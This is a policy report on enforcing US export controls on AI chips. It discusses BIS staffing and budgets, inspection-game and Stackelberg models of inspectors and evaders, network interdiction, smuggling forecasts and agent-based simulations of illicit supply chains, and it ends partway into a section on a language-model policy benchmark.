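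Sellers also have a limited view of later sales. Avellar and Grunewald, who favour stronger verification, accept that tracing the paperwork for every chip is not feasible. A builder has a contract with its distributor but not with the distributor's customers. Morrison Foerster advise sellers to test whether a customer's power, cooling and floor space match its order, and to write audit rights and cooperation with official checks into their contracts. Those clauses help with the first buyer. To reach later buyers, each firm would have to impose the same terms on the next, and a small reseller abroad may sign them without intending to comply.

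Nvidia recently formed an export control committee, according to The Korea Times. The committee's effect will depend on whether its members can stop a sale that the sales department wants.

### What BIS has to work with

BIS tests sellers' information mainly through *end-use checks*, in which officials visit the declared recipient. Mondaq reports 1,840 checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025, covering every kind of controlled good. Only 54 took place before shipment. Officers posted at American embassies and consulates carried out about 88% of all the checks.

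BIS has fewer than 200 special agents, about a dozen of them overseas, according to *New Revelations About Lutnick's Security Detail Put Commerce's Priorities Under Scrutiny* (2026), a summary by the conservative site RedState of reporting by The Atlantic. If that dozen made all the embassy-based visits, each officer made roughly 135 in the year, or more than one every two working days. Officers on that schedule can confirm that a building exists and read some labels, but they would struggle to test several hundred servers.

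The Atlantic also reported that Commerce had moved some BIS agents to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's security detail. Two former officials said three or four typically served at a time. Commerce confirmed temporary assignments and cited threats against Lutnick. It says it has more agents than before but gave no figures. It is not known whether any chip investigation suffered. Former officials separately estimated that up to 50 skilled employees had left over 18 months. On 20 November 2026, the department's inspector general opened an evaluation of how BIS oversees advanced chips.

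The administration asked Congress for $450 million for BIS for fiscal year 2027, which began on 1 October 2026. House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Summary* describes this as $215 million more than the year before, which implies $235 million for 2026. Nearly $152 million of the request would pay for 290 more enforcement agents and 23 support specialists, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026).

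Congress has not yet provided the money. The House Appropriations Committee approved its spending bill in May by 32 votes to 28 (Bloomberg Government, *House Appropriators Approve $77 Billion CJS Spending Bill*, 2026), and *H.R. 8845* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) contains the full $450 million. The Senate Appropriations Committee released its bill on 12 November, with $414.2 million for BIS (*Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, 2026). In late November, headlines alongside Defense Daily's *$3.7 Billion Boost for NSSL Largest Recommended Increase for DAF* described unsettled spending totals and preparations for another stopgap bill.

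The two chambers were much further apart a year earlier. For 2026, the House committee proposed $303 million (Export Compliance Daily, *House Funding Bill Backs Big Budget Boost for BIS*, 2025), while the Senate committee backed $211 million (Export Compliance Daily, *Senate Funding Bill Has Smaller Budget Hike for BIS Than House Version*, 2025). The final $235 million was closer to the Senate's figure. Both bills for 2027 would give BIS a far larger increase.

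Lutnick told the House subcommittee that the new agents would pay for themselves through fines. Penalties in 2025 exceeded the annual cost of the new posts, but the total in any year can depend on one or two large settlements. An agency that had to fund itself through fines would also have reason to pursue solvent American companies over small resellers abroad, whose fines it may never collect.

More staff would not have prevented the delay between the opening of the Megaspeed inquiry in 2024 and the company's listing in November 2026. RedState reports that several other departments had supported the listing, and that Bessent said "Commerce has the pen". Eastland and Diaz report in *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe* that the same notice also named a Singapore unit of Alibaba, which denies diverting chips.

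For 17 months after Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, other sellers had no official public warning about the company. Such a delay can be justified, since investigators sometimes keep a suspect's name quiet while they gather evidence. But a listing removes sellers' doubt, because every firm that screens its customers will find the name.

### Singapore, Malaysia and Taiwan

American officers can visit sites abroad, but local authorities can question witnesses, seize records and make arrests. ALX, a company in California, failed an end-use check in Singapore, according to Morrison Foerster. The failed check gave American prosecutors evidence against ALX, but Singapore's police have to find the recipients and their goods.

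Singapore's prosecutors rely on local fraud law, so they must prove that a false statement was made and who was responsible for it. The police could not do this in Alice Huang's case. Prosecutors also depend on American agencies to share what they know, and Singapore says those agencies were slow to share information about Megaspeed.

Malaysia's permit requirement is easier to enforce in this respect because it applies to the movement of the chips, so officials don't have to prove what the buyer told the supplier. It doesn't help if a Chinese company rents chips that stay in Malaysia, or if a false export declaration goes unnoticed.

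The allegations in Taiwan's indictment over B300 chips are unproven, but the indictment shows that Taiwanese prosecutors will bring their own cases. They can reach local employees and company records that an American court might wait years to get.

All three governments earn revenue from the trade they would be policing, while the security benefit goes largely to the United States. The licence rule of November 2026 may change these incentives in Singapore and Malaysia, where honest buyers now face delays partly because of diversion by others.

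### Which remedies change the incentives?

*Accredited private auditors* would raise the chance that somebody reviews the seller's file. Avellar and Grunewald note that no accreditation system exists yet, and they propose one because BIS cannot hire enough staff to keep up with the volume of goods. They rate audits of sellers' know-your-customer checks as moderately effective. In the example, an audit rate of one in ten was enough, and the auditor didn't have to find any diverted chips. Audits would be less reliable if sellers chose their auditors, because a firm that depends on the seller for next year's contract has a reason to accept a signed statement as a proper check. BIS could assign auditors, repeat a sample of their work and withdraw accreditation from those who miss obvious problems.

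*Rewards for whistleblowers* can raise both the detection rate and the chance of proving knowledge, because an insider can often supply messages that show what managers knew. If rewards doubled the detection rate in the example to 50% and tripled the chance of proof to 30%, the expected penalty would rise from $50,000 to $300,000, and checking would be worth its cost even without a new legal duty. Rewards would also worry evaders, since the warehouse workers, drivers and bookkeepers they rely on could report them. The House bill lets BIS spend its money on "awards of compensation to informers", but it does not guarantee anyone a payment or a fixed share of the penalty. A worker in Malaysia who risks losing a job and perhaps being sued would want firmer terms. BIS would also need agents to sort useful tips from false ones.

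*Stricter duties on distributors* would put the obligation closer to the buyer. A distributor might have to identify the final user before it ships, record the serial numbers and report resales. BIS could then penalise a missing record without proving what anyone knew. Only a few large distributors supply the many small resellers, so auditors would have few companies to visit, and those companies have too much future business at stake to ignore a fine. A determined reseller could still invent a user, and the rules would also burden honest resellers, some of whom would have to reveal their customers to a distributor that might compete for them.

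The distributor duty is the best place to start, provided that an independent party audits it, because it covers the part of the chain where BIS has the least information but still has companies it can punish. It would do little if a distributor's own managers helped falsify the records. BIS would need an informant to catch them, so rewards for informants are worth funding even if most tips turn out to be useless.

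## What does game theory say about inspectors and evaders?

Game theory is the mathematics of choices that depend on each other. It applies to export enforcement because evaders react to how often an agency inspects, and the agency reacts to how much diversion it finds. The agency therefore can't treat the detection rate as fixed, although a seller deciding whether to check a customer can.

The models below are general. They were designed with train tickets, benefit claims, parking and arms treaties in mind, and none was fitted to data on chips. They are still useful for testing policies on paper. Some policies that sound obviously helpful turn out to do little in these models.

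### When does a threat deter?

The simplest condition goes back to the economist Gary Becker, whose approach Becker (1974) set out in *Crime and Punishment*. An offender weighs the gain from a violation against the punishment to expect, so a threat works when

chance of detection × penalty > gain

Suppose a broker would make $150,000 from one diverted order and would pay $1.5 million if caught. Diversion stops being profitable on average once the chance of detection passes 10%. If the authorities also confiscate the gain, the threshold drops to about 9%. Both figures assume a broker who cares only about average profit, and a cautious one would be deterred by a lower chance of detection.

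Real prices leave a smaller margin for deterrence. The Earthmade and Shenzhen prices, about $35,000 and $50,000 a chip, differ by $15,000. BIS's maximum civil penalty, twice the value of the goods, would be $70,000 a chip, so the chance of paying it would have to exceed 21% to cancel the gain. Epoch AI's median detection rate is slightly higher, at 25%, but it includes cases that never lead to a fine. If half of the detected cases led to a fine, the chance of paying would be 12.5%, and diversion would be profitable. This calculation shows only that the margin is thin, because the two prices come from different deals and it leaves out the middlemen's costs and the threat of prison.

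Under Becker's condition, a government can replace inspections with penalties. If it doubles the fine, it can halve the number of checks and keep the same deterrence. This is tempting because a fine costs almost nothing to announce, while inspectors need salaries.

### The inspection game

Becker's condition takes the chance of detection as given. In an *inspection game*, the agency chooses that chance, and each side's best choice depends on the other's. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) sets out the standard version with four quantities. Some of the letters used for them had different meanings in the seller's calculation.

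- *g*, the evader's gain from a diversion
- *p*, the penalty if an inspection catches it
- *k*, the cost of an inspection
- *r*, the inspector's reward for a catch

| | Agency inspects | Agency doesn't inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer diverts | Buyer: g − p; agency: r − k | Buyer: g; agency: 0 |
| Buyer complies | Buyer: 0; agency: −k | Buyer: 0; agency: 0 |

The penalty for being caught diverting goods is larger than the gain from diverting them, and the agency's reward for catching a diverter is larger than the cost of inspecting, so no pair of fixed choices is stable. If the agency always inspected, buyers would comply and the inspections would be wasted, but if it then stopped, buyers would divert and inspecting would be worthwhile again. In the only equilibrium, both sides randomise, each at a rate that leaves the other with nothing to gain by changing its behaviour.

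Let *x* be the share of orders that buyers divert. An inspection earns r − k on a diverted order and loses k on an honest one, so on average it earns

x(r − k) − (1 − x)k = xr − k

Not inspecting earns zero. The agency is indifferent when xr = k, which gives a violation rate of **x = k/r**.

Let *y* be the share of orders that the agency inspects. Diverting then earns

y(g − p) + (1 − y)g = g − yp

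Complying earns zero, so the buyer is indifferent at an inspection rate of **y = g/p**.

Each side's rate depends only on the other side's payoffs. In the broker's case, with an inspection cost of $5,000 and a reward of $100,000, buyers divert 5% of orders and the agency inspects 10%. The table shows what happens to 1,000 orders, first in this case and then with one change at a time.

| | Diverted | Inspected | Caught | Diverted without detection |
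|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original case | 50 | 100 | 5 | 45 |
| Penalty doubled to $3 million | 50 | 50 | 2.5 | 47.5 |
| Inspection cost halved to $2,500 | 25 | 100 | 2.5 | 22.5 |
| Inspections catch only half of diversions | 100 | 200 | 10 | 90 |

Doubling the penalty halves the inspection rate and leaves the violation rate unchanged. At first, the larger penalty deters some buyers and diversion falls below 5%. Inspections then no longer earn back their cost, so the agency cuts them until the expected penalty is back to $150,000, which now takes an inspection rate of only 5%. Diversion returns to its old level, and slightly more of it goes undetected because there are fewer inspections.

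Diversion falls if inspections become cheaper or if the agency places more value on catching violators. The reliability of inspections matters just as much, because if an evader's preparations defeat half of them, both the violation rate and the inspection rate double.

*Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) roughly tests one part of this theory on ticket checks in Munich's public transport. The game predicts that the inspection rate should equal the fare divided by the fine, and the city's figures came close. It also predicts that fines will exactly cover the cost of inspecting, but in 1997 the city treasurer complained that inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost. Avenhaus suggests that habitual fare dodgers recognised the inspectors before checks began, and that the inspectors took too little account of differences between passengers. An evader who has time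 to prepare a warehouse for a visit has the same advantage as fare dodgers who spot the inspectors early.

In Munich the fine is also the inspector's reward, so raising it does reduce fare dodging. The same would apply to an export agency that kept its fines, and Lutnick more or less assumes this when he argues that new agents would pay for themselves. But an agency that deterred everyone would collect no fines, so it can't rely on them for its budget and also aim to eliminate violations.

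### What changes when the inspector commits first?

In the games described so far, neither side moves first. In a *Stackelberg game*, one player publicly commits to a strategy and the other responds. Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (1995), in *Inspection Games*, argue that this model suits inspections because an inspector can publish a plan, while an evader cannot realistically announce a plan to break the law.

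Suppose the agency commits to inspecting a random 11% of orders. A buyer who diverts gains $150,000 and expects to lose $165,000, so the buyer complies. Inspections rise from 10% to 11%, and diversion falls from 5% to zero. Diversion stops mainly because the agency no longer cuts back inspections when violations become rare, and the extra inspections account for little of the drop.

An agency that cared only about catches would not make this commitment, because it would spend an average of $550 per order and catch nobody, whereas it breaks even in the original game. But the payoff table leaves out the harm that diversion does. In his model of arms control, by contrast, Avenhaus ranks compliance as the inspector's best outcome, a detected violation as worse, and an undetected one as worst. If each undetected diversion does $100,000 of harm and a catch prevents it, the agency without a commitment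 loses an average of $5,000 per order, nine times the cost of committing. A legislature that judges an agency by its number of cases therefore rewards it for not committing, which is the wrong strategy.

Commitment also makes raising the penalty useful again. Doubling it to $3 million lowers the inspection rate needed for deterrence to just over 5%, and diversion stays at zero. If staff can inspect only 7% of orders, the $3 million penalty deters diversion but the $1.5 million penalty does not.

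The promise is hard to keep because once nobody diverts, every inspection looks like a waste, and the agency is tempted to skip some. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) describes a commitment through a randomising device whose probabilities others can verify. Export control could achieve something similar with a legal minimum inspection rate and an outside body that draws the sample. BIS's yearly total of end-use checks is not a substitute, because a buyer of AI servers can infer almost nothing from it about its own odds of being checked.

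Avenhaus adds false alarms, which hurt both sides, to the model and lets the inspector choose how readily to raise an alarm. A stricter standard catches more violations but also leads to more false accusations. Full compliance is no longer an equilibrium if the inspector only chooses whether to check, but it is one if the inspector always checks and credibly announces a strict enough standard. The best standard is the mildest one that removes the incentive to violate, since anything stricter causes more false alarms without adding deterrence.

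### Inspections over time

The one-off game leaves out what an evader learns from watching the inspector. Von Stengel models an inspector with a limited number of visits to spread over a longer period and an inspected party that can count those visits. The game ends if the inspector detects a violation.

If an inspector has one visit in twelve months and the net penalty is ten times the gain from a diversion, the best schedule gives each of the first eleven months a 1-in-22 chance of the visit and the last month a 1-in-2 chance. An evader planning a single diversion can still expect half of the gain, because half the time the visit comes before the last month and a diversion after the visit is safe. If the inspector commits to the schedule, the evader complies as long as a visit remains, but the commitment no longer deters the evader after the last visit.

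A separate draw each month would solve this. If a site has a 10% chance of inspection every month, regardless of earlier visits, diverting always has a negative expected value, because the evader has a 90% chance of the gain and a 10% chance of losing ten times as much. Each site would average 1.2 visits a year. Some would have none and others three, but the total across several hundred sites would be steady enough to plan staffing.

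In von Stengel's model, an inspection detects a violation only if both occur in the same month. Chip inspectors have an advantage over the model's inspector because diverted servers stay missing, so a later visit can still find the gap, provided the officer tests the machines.

His other main result is that the inspector's best schedule doesn't depend on how many violations have already succeeded, so an agency can plan well without knowing what it has missed. This holds only if the penalty is proportional to what the violator stands to gain. A maximum fine of twice the goods' value roughly meets that condition.

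### Many buyers at once

Ishikawa and Fontanari replace the two calculating players with two populations that learn by imitation. In each round, a randomly chosen citizen and inspector compare their results with those of their counterparts in another pair, and may copy a counterpart who did better. In very large populations, crime and inspection rise and fall in endless cycles, and the average crime rate is still k/r. In small populations, random fluctuations eventually drive the cycle to an extreme where either everyone or no one commits crimes.

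One study simulated 1,000 citizens and 100 inspectors, running each setting 100,000 times. At the start, half of the citizens broke the law and half of the inspectors inspected. Crime nearly always died out when the penalty was very large, which the standard game doesn't predict. It also died out when the penalty barely exceeded the gain from crime, and died out least often at penalties in between.

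Neither the large nor the light penalty at the ends of the U is a good basis for setting fines. The large penalty works because the model scales all learning by the biggest payoff difference, so a huge fine slows the inspectors' reaction and they keep inspecting while crime disappears. A different scaling might give a different result. The light penalty works by first making every inspector inspect, which the authors call exceedingly slow. Crime stays extinct only because nobody in the model tries a behaviour that has died out, whereas in practice a new broker can always set up a company.

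The result for very few inspectors is more useful as a warning. In that case, the outcome depends on whether crime starts above or below k/r, and the penalty no longer matters. If crime starts out rare, inspectors quickly learn that looking for it isn't worthwhile, so they stop and crime becomes the norm. An agency could make the same mistake by moving staff away from any problem that seems small, even though BIS officers don't choose their work by copying better-paid colleagues, as the model's inspectors do.

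Two studies from 2026 return to commitment, this time with many strategic agents. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) models people who claim a benefit and an authority that announces in advance how often it will audit each kind of claim. Anyone who would gain more from the best lie than from an honest claim tells that lie, so false claims concentrate in the category with the highest payoff after accounting for audit risk. If an export agency rarely checked one category of declared customer, it should expect evaders to declare themselves in that category.

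The study judges each policy by the worst equilibrium it allows, and even then higher penalties or cheaper audits can only help the authority. This reverses the result of the two-player game, because here the authority can't go back to auditing less. Adapting audit rates to the pattern of claims brings no further benefit under the study's assumptions. One of those assumptions is that each claimant is too small to affect the totals, which is a poor description of a buyer as large as Company-1.

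Das and colleagues mention in passing that China fines unlicensed exporters five to ten times their illicit turnover. With fines that large, auditing 10% to 20% of exports would deter violations even if the whole turnover were profit. On the same assumption, the maximum US civil penalty, twice the value of the goods, would require auditing 50% of exports.

Evaders also differ in how much they have to lose. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, study applicants who can fake information, for example on a loan form. If everyone is audited at the same rate, the best policy deters those with the most to lose and tolerates some cheating by the rest, because catching the last few would take more auditing than it is worth. Some remaining diversion therefore does not prove that an agency has inspected too little.

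The same study qualifies Becker's argument that higher fines can replace inspectors. Applicants respond only to the probability of detection multiplied by the penalty, so a firm that doesn't bear the harm of false accusations prefers severe penalties and few checks. A planner who counts that harm prefers milder penalties and more checks, as an honest reseller in Singapore presumably would too.

In *When Simple is Near Optimal in Security Games*, Jalota, Ostrovsky and Pavone (2024) show that no known fast method can, in general, find the best way to allocate a limited number of officers across many sites. A simple rule that repeatedly picks the most valuable next assignment achieves at least half of the best possible result. With one extra officer, the rule does at least as well as the best plan without that officer. BIS would gain more from one extra agent overseas than from elaborate optimisation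 of where its agents go.

### How well does this fit chip diversion?

The models assume that a caught evader pays the penalty, but a foreign broker may be beyond the reach of American courts. If the courts can reach only one caught broker in four, the expected penalty after a catch falls from $1.5 million to $375,000, and the inspection rate needed for deterrence rises from 10% to 40%. If they can reach only one in twenty, the expected penalty is $75,000, which is less than the gain from evasion, so even inspecting every order would not deter brokers.

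Cutting off supply can penalize some buyers that a fine can't. A cloud company with honest customers would lose lawful business, but a front company has none and would lose only the chance to divert goods again.

A deposit collected before shipment would also be within reach. Cochinescu (2026), in *ECO/CPO-DAG*, proposes a system in which supply-chain firms put up money and forfeit it if their own signed records contradict each other. If *n* firms collude for a joint gain g and the chance of detection is *d*, the deposit from each must exceed

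g(1 − d) ÷ (n × d)

If cheating would yield $150,000 and has a 25% chance of being detected, deterring it would take a deposit of more than $450,000 from a single firm, or more than $150,000 from each of three colluding firms. The system can't detect consistent lies, and Company-1's papers were allegedly prepared to agree with one another. Large deposits would also keep out small, honest resellers.

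**State-backed buyers.** A government that wants computing power for its military may value it far above the market price. If the gain exceeds any penalty, no rate of inspection will deter that government. Game theorists have studied states as evaders, mostly under treaties. *A strategic model for state compliance verification* (2016) treats each illegal path to a weapon as a strategy open to the state, with an international inspectorate as its opponent. Modelling paths suits chips because a buyer blocked in one country can try another. The treaty setting fits badly, because a state that signs a treaty accepts the rules and usually the inspectors, whereas China's government accepts neither American export controls nor inspectors to enforce them.

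The game assumes one inspector with one set of interests, but inside a company, the person who orders the inspection may answer to the person who made the sale. That lowers the reward for catching a diversion, and if the reward falls below the cost of inspecting, nobody inspects and every buyer willing to divert does so. An insider can also make each inspection less reliable by warning the customer or, as prosecutors allege in the Super Micro case, arranging a friendly auditor.

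*Inspector Leadership*, a chapter on verification, points out that inspected parties comply in the vast majority of cases. The basic game, however, treats every buyer as a possible evader. If only 3% of buyers would consider diverting, diversion can't reach the 5% at which inspections become worthwhile in the worked case. An agency that inspected only when it was worthwhile would never inspect, and all of that 3% would divert.

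**Unknown payoffs.** In the game, both sides know all four numbers. An agency that believes the gain is $150,000 and commits to inspecting 11% of orders will deter nobody if the gain is actually $300,000. The same error is less drastic when buyers differ, because some will still have gains below the threshold. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show how an authority can learn such gains from its own audits, though it will set some rates badly along the way. For chips, street prices give a first estimate and cost much less to collect.

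### Which conclusions survive?

The claim that penalties don't affect violations is the least secure, because it assumes an agency that cuts inspections as soon as they stop being worthwhile. Congress sets BIS's budget a year at a time, and its officers don't earn a bounty for each catch, so in the short run a higher penalty leaves the inspection rate roughly unchanged and Becker's condition applies. Over several years, the game's result could still hold if legislators cut the budget because cases had become rare.

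Cheaper and more reliable inspections help in every version of the game, either by reducing diversion or by lowering the cost of preventing it. The case for inspecting at random, at a rate fixed in advance, is nearly as strong, but only for buyers with something to lose if they are caught. It would work best on large distributors, server builders and established cloud companies.

The agency has to stop the goods when the broker is beyond the reach of any court or the buyer is state-backed. A check before shipment can expose a buyer that doesn't exist or has nowhere to put the machines, but it can't expose a real data centre that will divert them later. Only about 3% of BIS's end-use checks in fiscal year 2025 took place while the goods could still be held back.

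## What do simulations show about how smuggling networks adapt?

In the inspection game, an evader decides only whether to divert. In practice, an evader who runs into a check can try another country, seller or front company. Researchers use simulations to study these workarounds, mostly for drugs, counterfeit parts and metals. Two of the studies below are about AI chips.

### Checks on a map of routes

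*Network interdiction* is the problem of placing a limited number of checks on a map of routes when an opponent will choose a route afterwards. It began with military supply lines, and fear of nuclear smuggling later revived interest in it, according to *Interdiction of a Markovian Evader* (2010). In the version that *New solution approaches for the maximum-reliability stochastic network interdiction problem* (2017) covers, goods have some chance of passing each link on the map undetected. If the links are independent, the chance for a whole route is

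p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

The evader takes the route with the highest result, and the defender places checks to make that highest result as low as possible. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so a computer can find the evader's best route much as a navigation app finds the shortest route.

Suppose evaders can send servers to a barred buyer through country A, B or C. Without extra checks, a shipment has a 90% chance of getting through by way of A, 85% by way of B and 80% by way of C, so they all use A. An agency has one inspection team, which halves the chance of getting through in whichever country it is stationed.

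If evaders send 100 shipments a month, 90 get through at first. The agency puts its team in A, and the next month only 45 get through. Then the evaders notice and move to B, where 85 get through. The team in A now catches nothing. The agency could mistake this for success, but only five fewer shipments a month are getting through than before it deployed the team. A second team in B would push the evaders to C, where 80 would get through.

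| Where the one team works | Through A | Through B | Through C | Evader's best chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 90% | 85% | 80% | 90% |
| Always in A, the busiest route | 45% | 85% | 80% | 85% |
| A random country each day (A 43%, B 34%, C 23% of days) | 71% | 71% | 71% | 71% |
| At a distributor that supplies all three routes | 45% | 42.5% | 40% | 45% |

The random schedule works better than a fixed post because it makes all three routes equally risky, so evaders gain nothing by switching. This depends on evaders not knowing where the team is that day. Posting the team at the distributor works best, but only if evaders can't buy from anyone else.

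*Optimal Interdiction of Unreactive Markovian Evaders* (2009) points out that standard models assume the evader knows where the checks are. A fixed post stops more shipments when evaders know less. If they chose among the three countries at random, an average of 85% of shipments would get through without the team and 70% with the team in A. But evaders can learn where the checks are. *On Greedy and Strategic Evaders in Sequential Interdiction Settings with Incomplete Information* (2018) describes a model in which the evader can change course at every stop after watching the defender. Evaders can learn a licence rule without watching the defender, because the government publishes the list of countries.

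To apply this method to chips, an agency would need to know the chance that a shipment gets through on each route. BIS's yearly totals of end-use checks don't provide that information.

### A 2023 forecast of chip smuggling

In *AI chip smuggling into China*, written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research organisation, Grunewald and Aird (2023) simulated two ways of diverting chips on a large scale in 2025. Their forecast assumed that people linked to the Chinese state would try to obtain large quantities of chips, and that governments would take no new measures to stop them.

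The two regimes resemble the two routes in Grunewald and Fist's later estimate. In one, many small front companies in ten countries buy from Nvidia's distributors. In the other, a few cloud fronts order thousands of chips directly from Nvidia or a server builder. The table gives central values, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| | Small front companies | Cloud fronts |
|---|---|---|
| Sellers or fronts | 21 distributors, growing 1.7-fold (1 to 3); 60% sell to a front at any time | 2 fronts (0.4 to 14) |
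| Orders per year | 3 fronts per distributor (0.3 to 35), 100 chips each (10 to 1,000) | 8,000 chips per front (1,000 to 60,000) |
| Share sent to China | All | 80% (40% to 99%) |
| Lost on the way | 2% (0.1% to 12%) | 2% (0.1% to 12%) |
| Simulated total for 2025 | 1,500 chips (10 to 190,000) | 14,000 chips (900 to 210,000) |

The count of 21 distributors came from Nvidia's website. Nearly all the other numbers were guesses, and Grunewald and Aird presented them as such. For the cloud fronts, multiplying the central values gives about 12,500 chips, close to the simulated result. For the small front companies, the same calculation gives about 6,300, roughly four times the reported 1,500, and the written assumptions don't explain the gap.

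Their overall forecast for 2025 was 5,500 chips, with a 95% interval from 150 to 200,000 and about a one-in-five chance that the total would exceed 25,000. The forecast rested partly on a general sense that large-scale smuggling is harder than it looks.

Later estimates for 2025 are 40 to 50 times the forecast, at 216,000 chips from ChinaTalk and 280,000 from Epoch AI. Both are above the forecast's upper limit, although the lower ends of their ranges fall inside its interval. These figures are also estimates, but other evidence suggests that the forecast was too low. *5G CATS* (2026), a proposal for controlling chips through mobile networks, cites a report that $1 billion of Nvidia chips reached restricted destinations in the three months to July 2025. At the Shenzhen trader's price of about $50,000 a chip, that is 20,000 chips, more than three times the forecast for the whole year.

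Order size helps explain the forecast's shortfall. The $510 million batch in the Super Micro indictment would have held roughly 14,000 chips at H100 prices, as many as Grunewald and Aird expected all the cloud fronts to divert in a year. Prosecutors allege that it left for China within about three weeks. The forecast's conditions don't explain the shortfall, because the measures Washington added after 2023 should have reduced diversion.

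The forecast also left out front companies in the United States, because Grunewald and Aird expected US customs and BIS to catch them more easily. Four of the seven American cases involve such a front or a small dealer, though these firms may be overrepresented because they are the easiest for American prosecutors to reach.

Another assumption was that smugglers would charge only enough to cover their costs, which would add 14% to the price of an H100 bought through small front companies and 1.6% to one bought through cloud fronts. The Earthmade and Shenzhen prices differ by about 43%. Grunewald and Aird had warned that smugglers might charge far more than their costs.

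The forecast was more accurate about places and methods than about quantities. Its ten likely transit countries included Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia, four of the five countries in BIS's November 2026 rule. It also predicted a central role for cloud companies two years before the investigations of Megaspeed became public, though Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

The simulation can't show how evaders would respond to tougher enforcement. It uses an average number of working front companies, which already allows for some being caught and replaced. A user can lower that number, but the model can't calculate how quickly new fronts would appear.

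### How a network replaces the people it loses

An *agent-based model*, a simulation in which many separate actors, called agents, follow their own rules and produce an overall pattern through their dealings, can represent that process. Van der Zwet, Barros and colleagues used one in *Opportunistic Organization of Illicit Supply Chains* (2025) to study how illegal trade recovers after the police remove people from it.

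The simulated network has 40 agents. Each chooses one job in a chain of three to five steps and can trade only with agents who do adjacent steps. An agent knows only what its contacts share. It changes jobs or trading partners when that would pay better, within its tolerance for risk. Two of the variants link a pair of chains, which either compete for agents or feed into each other. The main measure is how much can flow from the start of a chain to the end.

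The police remove one agent every second step, one every fourth step, or none. They either choose agents at random or follow leads, moving from each removed agent to one of its contacts until the trail ends. A newcomer replaces each removed agent. The researchers also varied group size, how often agents met and how much risk they accepted, for a total of 64,800 runs of 40 steps each.

Removing more agents reduced the flow, but the networks gradually filled the gaps. Van der Zwet and colleagues conclude that lasting disruption requires the police to remove people faster than the network can adapt. Removing agents by following leads did more damage than removing them at random when agents dealt with each other in small groups. With larger groups, the results were mixed, probably because most agents had other contacts to turn to.

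Some simulated agents became what the study calls low-visibility brokers, who have fewer contacts than average but connect parts of the network that would otherwise have few links. Networks with such brokers generally moved more goods. Police who target the people with the most contacts would tend to miss these brokers. In a chip scheme, the broker could be an outside fixer who knows one manager at a supplier and one buyer in China.

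Networks with bolder agents also moved more goods. But the number of removals in the model stays the same however much the agents trade, so boldness has no downside for the network. In reality, a larger scheme is easier to detect.

The simulated recovery is partly built in, because the researchers replace every lost agent. They justify this with studies of drug networks that quickly found new people. For chips, the assumption suits some roles better than others. A front company is much easier to replace than an executive who can lift a compliance hold at a server maker. Hao Global, for example, was a dormant firm until it began ordering chips. Van der Zwet and colleagues also cite research on Dutch cannabis networks, in which people with particular skills mattered more for recovery than people in central positions.

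The model also sets the supply at the start of the chain to an arbitrary value. A drug network may always find another grower, but an AI chip network depends on a few designers and server builders, any of which can stop selling to a suspected customer. The study describes itself as "rather theoretical". The model is more useful for showing which roles investigators should look for than for predicting how long a chip network would take to recover.

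### What happens when lawful supply shrinks

Aircraft and weapons often stay in service for decades after their electronic parts go out of production. Owners first buy replacements from authorised distributors, then from independent ones when the authorised stock runs out. Counterfeiters pose as independent distributors and sell fake or used parts as new. Akhavantaheri, Sandborn and Das built an agent-based model of this market in *An Enterprise Network Model for Understanding and Disrupting Illicit Counterfeit Electronic Part Supply Chains*.

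The agents are manufacturers, authorised distributors, independent distributors, counterfeiters and the customers who build or maintain equipment. Each tries to earn the best return over its own time horizon, which may be a single sale for an internet broker and decades for a large contractor. Buyers and sellers bargain over price and delivery time. Buyers can test what arrives, but more accurate tests cost more and delay delivery.

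One experiment tested buybacks, in which a manufacturer that discontinues a part takes back its distributors' unsold stock. When production stopped, 11% of delivered parts were counterfeit. The share then rose under every policy, including no buyback, and rose further when the manufacturer took back stock quickly. With less genuine stock available, customers had to buy from independent sellers, and counterfeiters filled the demand. Akhavantaheri and colleagues recommend giving distributors time to return their stock.

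The other experiment excluded any independent distributor caught selling a counterfeit. Exclusions lasted between zero and 1,000 time steps, and every firm learned about them. Excluded distributors could learn from experience how carefully to test their goods. While the manufacturer still made the part, exclusion had little effect, because independent distributors sold only a small share of the parts. After production ended, longer exclusions reduced the share of counterfeits.

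Buyers of diverted chips usually know about the diversion and help hide it, unlike buyers of counterfeits, who are victims and want to detect them. The model's tests and reputations therefore have no close equivalent among chip evaders. Its explanation for the buyback result is easier to apply, since a cut in lawful supply can send customers to unlawful sellers. Reports of heavy dealer sales in China while the US government was blocking the H20 fit this pattern, but they don't prove that the block caused the sales.

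Exclusion would probably work less well against chip smuggling than in the model, where the number of firms is fixed and a distributor shut out for 1,000 steps can't return under a new name. The owner of a real front company can simply register another one. Excluding a large distributor with years of business to lose would come closer to the simulated result.

Trade can also move to another country when a government closes one route. *Pattern Recognition of Aluminium Arbitrage in Global Trade Data* (Bin Ramli, 2025) simulates a ban on East Asian aluminium by a large North American economy. In the simulation, the trade moved to intermediaries, mainly in southern Europe and in countries near the one imposing the ban. The ban is hypothetical, so nobody can check the forecast against a result. The surge in American antimony imports from Thailand and Mexico after China's real ban is stronger evidence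 of the same effect.

Bin Ramli also warns that large ports inflate trade figures, because goods in transit can look like imports for local use. This also makes chip shipments to Singapore hard to interpret. Aluminium is otherwise a poor guide to chips, because many firms sell it and traders can melt it down and recast it. Nearly every controlled AI chip comes from one designer, which can limit its shipments to a suspicious intermediary.

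### Language models as governments and companies

In *GPS-BENCH*, Le, Bui and colleagues (2026) tested whether large language models can predict whom a policy affects and whether it helps or harms them. They gave each simulated party a dated public record of its filings, lobbying and past actions, then had a language model play that party. Their running example is the US chip controls of October 2022.

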